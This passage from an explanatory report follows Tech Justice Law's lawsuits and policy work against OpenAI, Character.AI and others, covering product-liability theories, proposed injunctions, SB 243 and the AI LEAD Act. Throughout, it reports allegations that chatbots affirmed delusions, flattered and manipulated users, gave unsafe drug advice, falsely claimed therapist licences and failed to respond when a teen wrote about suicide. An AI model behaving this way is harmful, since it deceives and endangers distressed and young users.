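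The number of suits has grown quickly since. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen as of a hearing on 24 July, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to reach 50 or more. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

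TJL brought only some of these suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted a dozen earlier TJL complaints against OpenAI in California and four more on 14 October, when eight state attorneys general filed parallel suits. That would make TJL's share at most about half.

### How the claims have widened

The November 2025 cases mostly describe people who became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT or lost touch with reality while using it. TJL's 2026 cases test the same law on different facts, and the law will be harder to apply to some of them.

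In May, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, sued OpenAI over drug advice from ChatGPT. They allege that he trusted ChatGPT as an authority and used it to experiment with drugs in ways he thought were safe, according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). Their suit is closer to the mushroom encyclopedia case than Raine is, because the alleged harm came from wrong information. They will have to persuade a court that the defect lay in how ChatGPT gives advice and not merely in the advice itself.

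Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI at the start of July. In 2025 he survived a suicide attempt during a manic episode with religious delusions. His complaint, *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, brought by Tech Justice Law (TJL), alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his suspicion that he was a messianic figure even though he had told it about his diagnosis. TJL and its co-counsel call it the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people, according to So (2026), in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*. While OpenAI uses the earlier illness as a defence in Raine, Lines makes his part of the claim, since a company whose product has recorded a user's diagnosis can less easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

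Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also adds a claim of negligent undertaking. Someone who has no duty to help a stranger but starts helping can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or the stranger relies on the help. The claim could get around the lack of a general duty to rescue, because OpenAI chose to build responses for users in distress. But if offering safeguards creates liability, a cautious company might offer fewer of them.

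An announcement by Tech Justice Law covers three of the October cases. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The announcement lists a new claim, invasion of privacy, along with manslaughter and aiding suicide, which date back to the November 2025 cases. Bernard and Hendrix counted a fourth suit, by James Gates, which is not in the announcement.

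The remaining October case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel, alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and led him towards the belief that life was suffering. When Mathias wrote about suicide, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert anyone. TJL describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

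If the evidence supports that description, OpenAI won't be able to argue, as it does in Raine, that the user had earlier risk factors. The case also tests newer safeguards. OpenAI had introduced parental controls seven months earlier and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the last conversations probably involved a later model. However, conversation about Stoic philosophy is about as close to protected speech as a chatbot's output can get. The claim therefore looks weakest on the philosophy and strongest on what the system did after a child said he was thinking of suicide.

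### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

In its filings in the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims fail. The families argue that OpenAI made design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, that are product defects like any others. The proceeding's title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, since a court can name a group of cases after what the plaintiffs allege.

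Both sides can cite social media decisions. In March 2023, a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim in Jacobs v. Meta, reasoning that Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, was "more akin to a service than a product". In November 2023, the federal judge in charge of the adolescent addiction cases against social media companies declined to decide whether whole platforms were products and instead asked whether each challenged feature was one. Judge Conway later took a similar approach in Garcia.

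The reasoning in Jacobs does not fit ChatGPT well, because ChatGPT mostly connects a user with OpenAI's own model and not with other people. The feature-by-feature approach fits better but would produce a mixed result. Parental controls or a stored memory look like parts of a product, whereas sycophancy is as hard to separate from content here as it is under the First Amendment. National Law Review adds that, since nobody programs a model's individual sentences, it may be hard to say which part of the design was defective and what the alternative would have been. The Raines' allegations about written instructions are one way around that problem.

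Losing this dispute would not end the litigation. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the product liability claims in California's coordinated litigation over social media but let the negligence claim continue (*Social Media Cases*, 2023). Her later *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) notes that she did so despite the companies' argument that Section 230 barred the claim. In March 2026 a jury in that litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiff won without strict liability, and for the families suing OpenAI this is probably the most useful precedent in practice, though the case was not about a chatbot.

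None of these rulings binds Schulman. He could also wait for the evidence before deciding the question, as a San Diego judge provisionally did in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), accepting the allegation that the Uber app was a product as enough to survive a demurrer. An appeal would go to California's First Appellate District, and a published decision there would bind trial courts throughout the state.

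As of early December 2026, Schulman had apparently not set a trial date or ruled on a demurrer or on Section 230.

In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let Lyons v. OpenAI, a federal suit that does not involve TJL, proceed (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The suit concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. First County Bank's case in the coordinated proceeding concerns her death. OpenAI had asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one. He refused, but he did not consider whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the allegations would support a claim. One of his reasons may still matter in San Francisco. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company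 knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about users harming themselves and users harming others.

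## Policy work outside the courtroom

A verdict against OpenAI would compensate a family but might not change ChatGPT. So TJL has also set out what courts should order chatbot companies to do, complained to regulators, and endorsed a federal bill that would give injured users a new right to sue.

### What a court could order

TJL's most detailed proposals are in *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Four of its eight authors, including Jain, worked at TJL, and the others came from the Knight-Georgetown Institute and the University of Southern California. The paper reviews nearly 100 earlier settlements and court orders, on subjects from tobacco to policing, and concludes that damages alone are unlikely to make products safer. In 2026, for example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, about as much as Meta made in profit every two or three days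 in 2024. The paper therefore calls for injunctions, which are court orders that require a company to do something or stop doing it.

Their preferred orders would change the chatbot itself. A court could ban replies that use emotional manipulation to keep someone talking, along with designs that imitate people or increase sycophancy. Where a ban for everyone would go too far, the company would have to change the default settings. Minors would start with a version without humanlike features, and anyone who switched off a safety setting would see a warning about the risk.

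A court could also limit what a chatbot remembers within and between conversations. The company could not use a minor's personal data to target advertising, or use the chatbot's memory to tailor replies that contain advertising. TJL had already objected to advertising in ChatGPT for users of any age. In its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI’s Announcement of ChatGPT’s Advertising Pivot* (2026), Sarah Kay Wiley accused OpenAI of monetising "users' most intimate chat data".

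The most drastic proposal is to make companies delete data they collected unlawfully, along with any models built from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete its facial recognition images and the algorithms it had built from them. A similar order could force a chatbot company to scrap an entire model. Chapman and colleagues concede that it is hard to confirm that data, or a model derived from it, has been deleted.

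The paper rates reporting buttons, parental controls and time limits as less promising, because few people use them. A company would have to show that a control reduced the harm, not just that it existed. Age checks would need to offer several methods and measure how often they let children in and keep adults out. The paper leaves out staff training and consent prompts, both staples of earlier settlements, because it found little sign that training changes design and because people stop reading the prompts.

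### How anyone would know it had complied

If a court barred a chatbot from making users feel guilty for ending a conversation, under the proposal a senior compliance officer would be responsible for the change inside the company, and staff could no longer earn bonuses for longer sessions. The opioid settlements set a precedent when drug companies agreed to stop tying pay to sales volume.

An independent monitor would then report to the court or regulator. The monitor could inspect internal records, interview employees and send in technical auditors to examine the company's tests and design decisions. The company would also run a "universal holdout", excluding one group of users from its design changes for at least a year and comparing them with everyone else. Outside researchers would survey users over the same period without relying on the company's cooperation. An independent archive would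 publish documents from the litigation, as happened with tobacco.

The holdout suits a social media feed better than a dangerous chatbot. If the holdout covered the court-ordered change, the comparison group would keep using the manipulative version for a year. A court would probably have to exempt urgent safety fixes, and the experiment would then provide less evidence about their effects.

The paper cites the privacy lawyer Joseph Jerome, who has argued that rules about internal governance can become box-ticking exercises. It accepts that companies will be tempted to sideline such rules, and responds that governance should supplement changes to the product, never replace them. That seems right, but a harder problem is that many of the paper's precedents are settlements, which show what companies will agree to and not what a judge can impose. If a judge ordered an unwilling company to stop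 its chatbot from flattering users, the order would revive the First Amendment dispute from Garcia in a sharper form, because the judge would be controlling what the chatbot may write in future. This difficulty largely disappears if the company consents to the same terms.

The paper also says that attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to enforce the measurement requirements, which need years of supervision. TJL represents private plaintiffs, so it may depend on others to obtain some of what it recommends. The terms of the Garcia settlement are secret, so the public can't tell whether it included any such measures.

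### Therapists and companions

In June 2025 TJL joined a complaint by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, asking the FTC and state officials to investigate "therapist" chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The chatbots allegedly claimed licences they did not have. Garcia's suit had also raised the problem of chatbots posing as therapists. The federation later became TJL's client in the suit over scam advertising on Facebook.

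This is probably the clearest use of TJL's principle that using software should not excuse conduct that would be illegal for a person, since states already punish people who pose as licensed therapists. It also requires only a narrow fix, because a company can block false claims about licences without banning conversations about feelings. Character.AI responds that it tells users its Characters are fictional. That is a reasonable defence when users know they are role-playing, but much less so when a distressed user asks whether the therapist is real and the chatbot says that it is.

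TJL and two youth advocacy groups, Young People's Alliance and Encode, had already filed a complaint with the FTC about the companion app Replika in January 2025. According to Dinçer (2025), then TJL's policy counsel, they accused Replika of deceiving and manipulating young people, in part by using people's social media information to promote the app without their consent.

### Chatbots for children

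In May 2025, Dinçer responded to plans by Meta and Google to offer chatbots to young people. Google's plan included children under 13 whose parents used its Family Link service. She called the products "artificial intimacy" and said TJL opposed deploying chatbots on young people. She cited a Meta employee's warning against testing such capabilities on people whose brains were still developing, and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found that Meta's chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with minors. Google argued that the tools could help children learn. Dinçer replied that a parent's blanket consent, given for educational reasons, might weaken children's protection under federal privacy law.

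Character.AI raised its minimum age to 18 that October. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction*, Jain described this as an example of the industry's habit of making "minimal product changes" after the damage. Her complaint must have been mostly about the timing, since TJL had wanted minors kept away from chatbots. TJL listed its own lawsuit among the causes of the change, along with investigations by attorneys general and newer suits. It is difficult to say how much each contributed.

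OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports that the service is for ages 13 to 17, restricts material about suicide and sex, and bars the chatbot from forming personal connections or suggesting that it has emotions. OpenAI estimates users' ages, partly from what they ask, and moves those it identifies as minors to the teen version. Jain did not ask OpenAI to withdraw the service. In a statement that TJL posted on its site in September, she called for openness about how OpenAI builds its products and for independent testing, because no one can hold a company to its word if it polices itself.

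OpenAI's Ann O'Leary defended the service as a way to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material. The restrictions on humanlike behaviour are close to what TJL and its co-authors recommended in May. But Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, pointed out that long-term memory stayed on unless a parent intervened. Jain has the better argument on independent testing, since outsiders can't otherwise tell how well the restrictions work.

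TJL's statements sometimes treat allegations as findings. In *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), Jain said that TJL's lawsuits had "uncovered" that OpenAI knew from the start that the model was particularly dangerous. The plaintiffs have alleged this, but no court has found it.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, one of the first state laws on companion chatbots, in October 2025. The law covers systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Whether it covers a general assistant like ChatGPT is arguable.

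Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year, including the number of crisis referrals they made.

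Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, because they only have to show that the operator broke a specific duty and that this injured them. The law will not help most of the families in the San Francisco cases, whose relatives died before it took effect.

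The reporting duty is weak by the standards of TJL's proposals. A count of referrals alone could make ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine look like a success, and the law doesn't provide for an independent monitor to check what happened after each referral.

Garcia campaigned for SB 243, but TJL has no documented role in it. TJL says it filed court briefs supporting two other California laws, one on designing online services for children and the other on addictive social media feeds. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had challenged both.

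NetChoice has since objected to rules for AI companions in testimony against a Connecticut bill, SB 5. It argued that the bill would dictate speech according to its content, push companies into checking ages, and rely on vague terms such as "reasonably foreseeable". The objection about ages is weaker in California, where the extra duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors. The objection about speech is stronger, at least against the required suicide protocol, which affects what a chatbot may write. Newsom defended SB 243 by saying that technology without guardrails can exploit and endanger children, which explains the law's purpose but does not answer the constitutional objection. A better reply is that "this is an AI" is a short factual disclosure, which courts usually allow governments to require.

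NetChoice also warned of a patchwork of state laws, a concern the Trump administration shares. Tech Justice Law Project condemned the president's executive order against state AI regulation as an attack on the states' constitutional right to protect their residents.

### The AI LEAD Act

Garcia testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025, as did Matthew Raine, whose complaint TJL had helped file the month before. TJL quoted Garcia as saying she had not been allowed to see her son's "last, final words" because Character.AI called them trade secrets. She presumably meant the company's full record, since her complaint quotes part of his last exchange with the chatbot. She also accused the company of using his messages to train its models.

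At that hearing Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, previewed a bill that he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September. TJL was one of 12 organisations to endorse it, along with the Social Media Victims Law Center and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Jain argued that product liability makes companies consider safety throughout development, not only after something goes wrong. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said the bill builds on testimony from TJL's clients, but did not claim that TJL had drafted any of the bill.

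The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for carelessness in design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or, under strict liability, for a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous. Terms of service that waive these rights would be unenforceable.

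Two definitions matter especially for chatbots. "Harm" includes mental anguish, and "design" includes the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A company could therefore not escape liability just by saying that nobody had programmed the chatbot to say a particular sentence.

In other respects, the bill is less generous to plaintiffs than California law. A plaintiff claiming careless design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, says that states could keep stronger protections. Californians would mainly gain a separate federal claim that did not depend on how state judges classify ChatGPT.

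The bill would apply to new suits even if the harm occurred before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises due process and fairness concerns. Courts usually let Congress change civil liability for past conduct if it does so clearly and for a rational reason, so the fairness concern is probably stronger than the due process one. The bill also defines an AI system so broadly that, read literally, the definition might cover an ordinary route planner.

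NetChoice, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and eight other organisations objected more broadly in a letter about a different chatbot bill, the CHAT Act. They argued that small companies often can't absorb compliance costs and that lawmakers should first see how existing law applies, according to the R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors say in a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee that their bill prescribes no steps for developing AI and leaves companies free to innovate. That distinction is fair, and the bill largely adapts existing product law, which is close to what the letter recommends. But a small developer would still need insurance and lawyers. Congress also can't settle the free-speech question by declaring, as the bill does, that its rules do not implicate expressive speech.

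The bill has not advanced since its introduction. BillTrack50 gives its last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee that same day, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced. Durbin is leaving the Senate, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Senate negotiators have since worked on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). TJL has no documented position on that draft. Jain had said in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Expert Voices on Atrocity Prevention* (2025) that she favoured a duty of care because lawmakers can't list every future harm. She thought such a duty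 was unlikely to become law, and acknowledged that some litigators consider it redundant, or even weaker than the duties companies already have.

### Tracking cases and working abroad

TJL built the Tech-Related Actions and Litigation Tracker with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and a Georgetown University programme. The tracker covers lawsuits and regulatory actions against technology companies, mostly in US federal courts, with selected state and foreign cases.

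On 4 August 2026 Tiffany Gillis Brown testified for TJL before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, alongside other digital rights groups, about holding digital platforms accountable. In June, according to TJL, it had joined a coalition of human rights groups in a court filing to remind both sides in the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration that international law still applies to AI.
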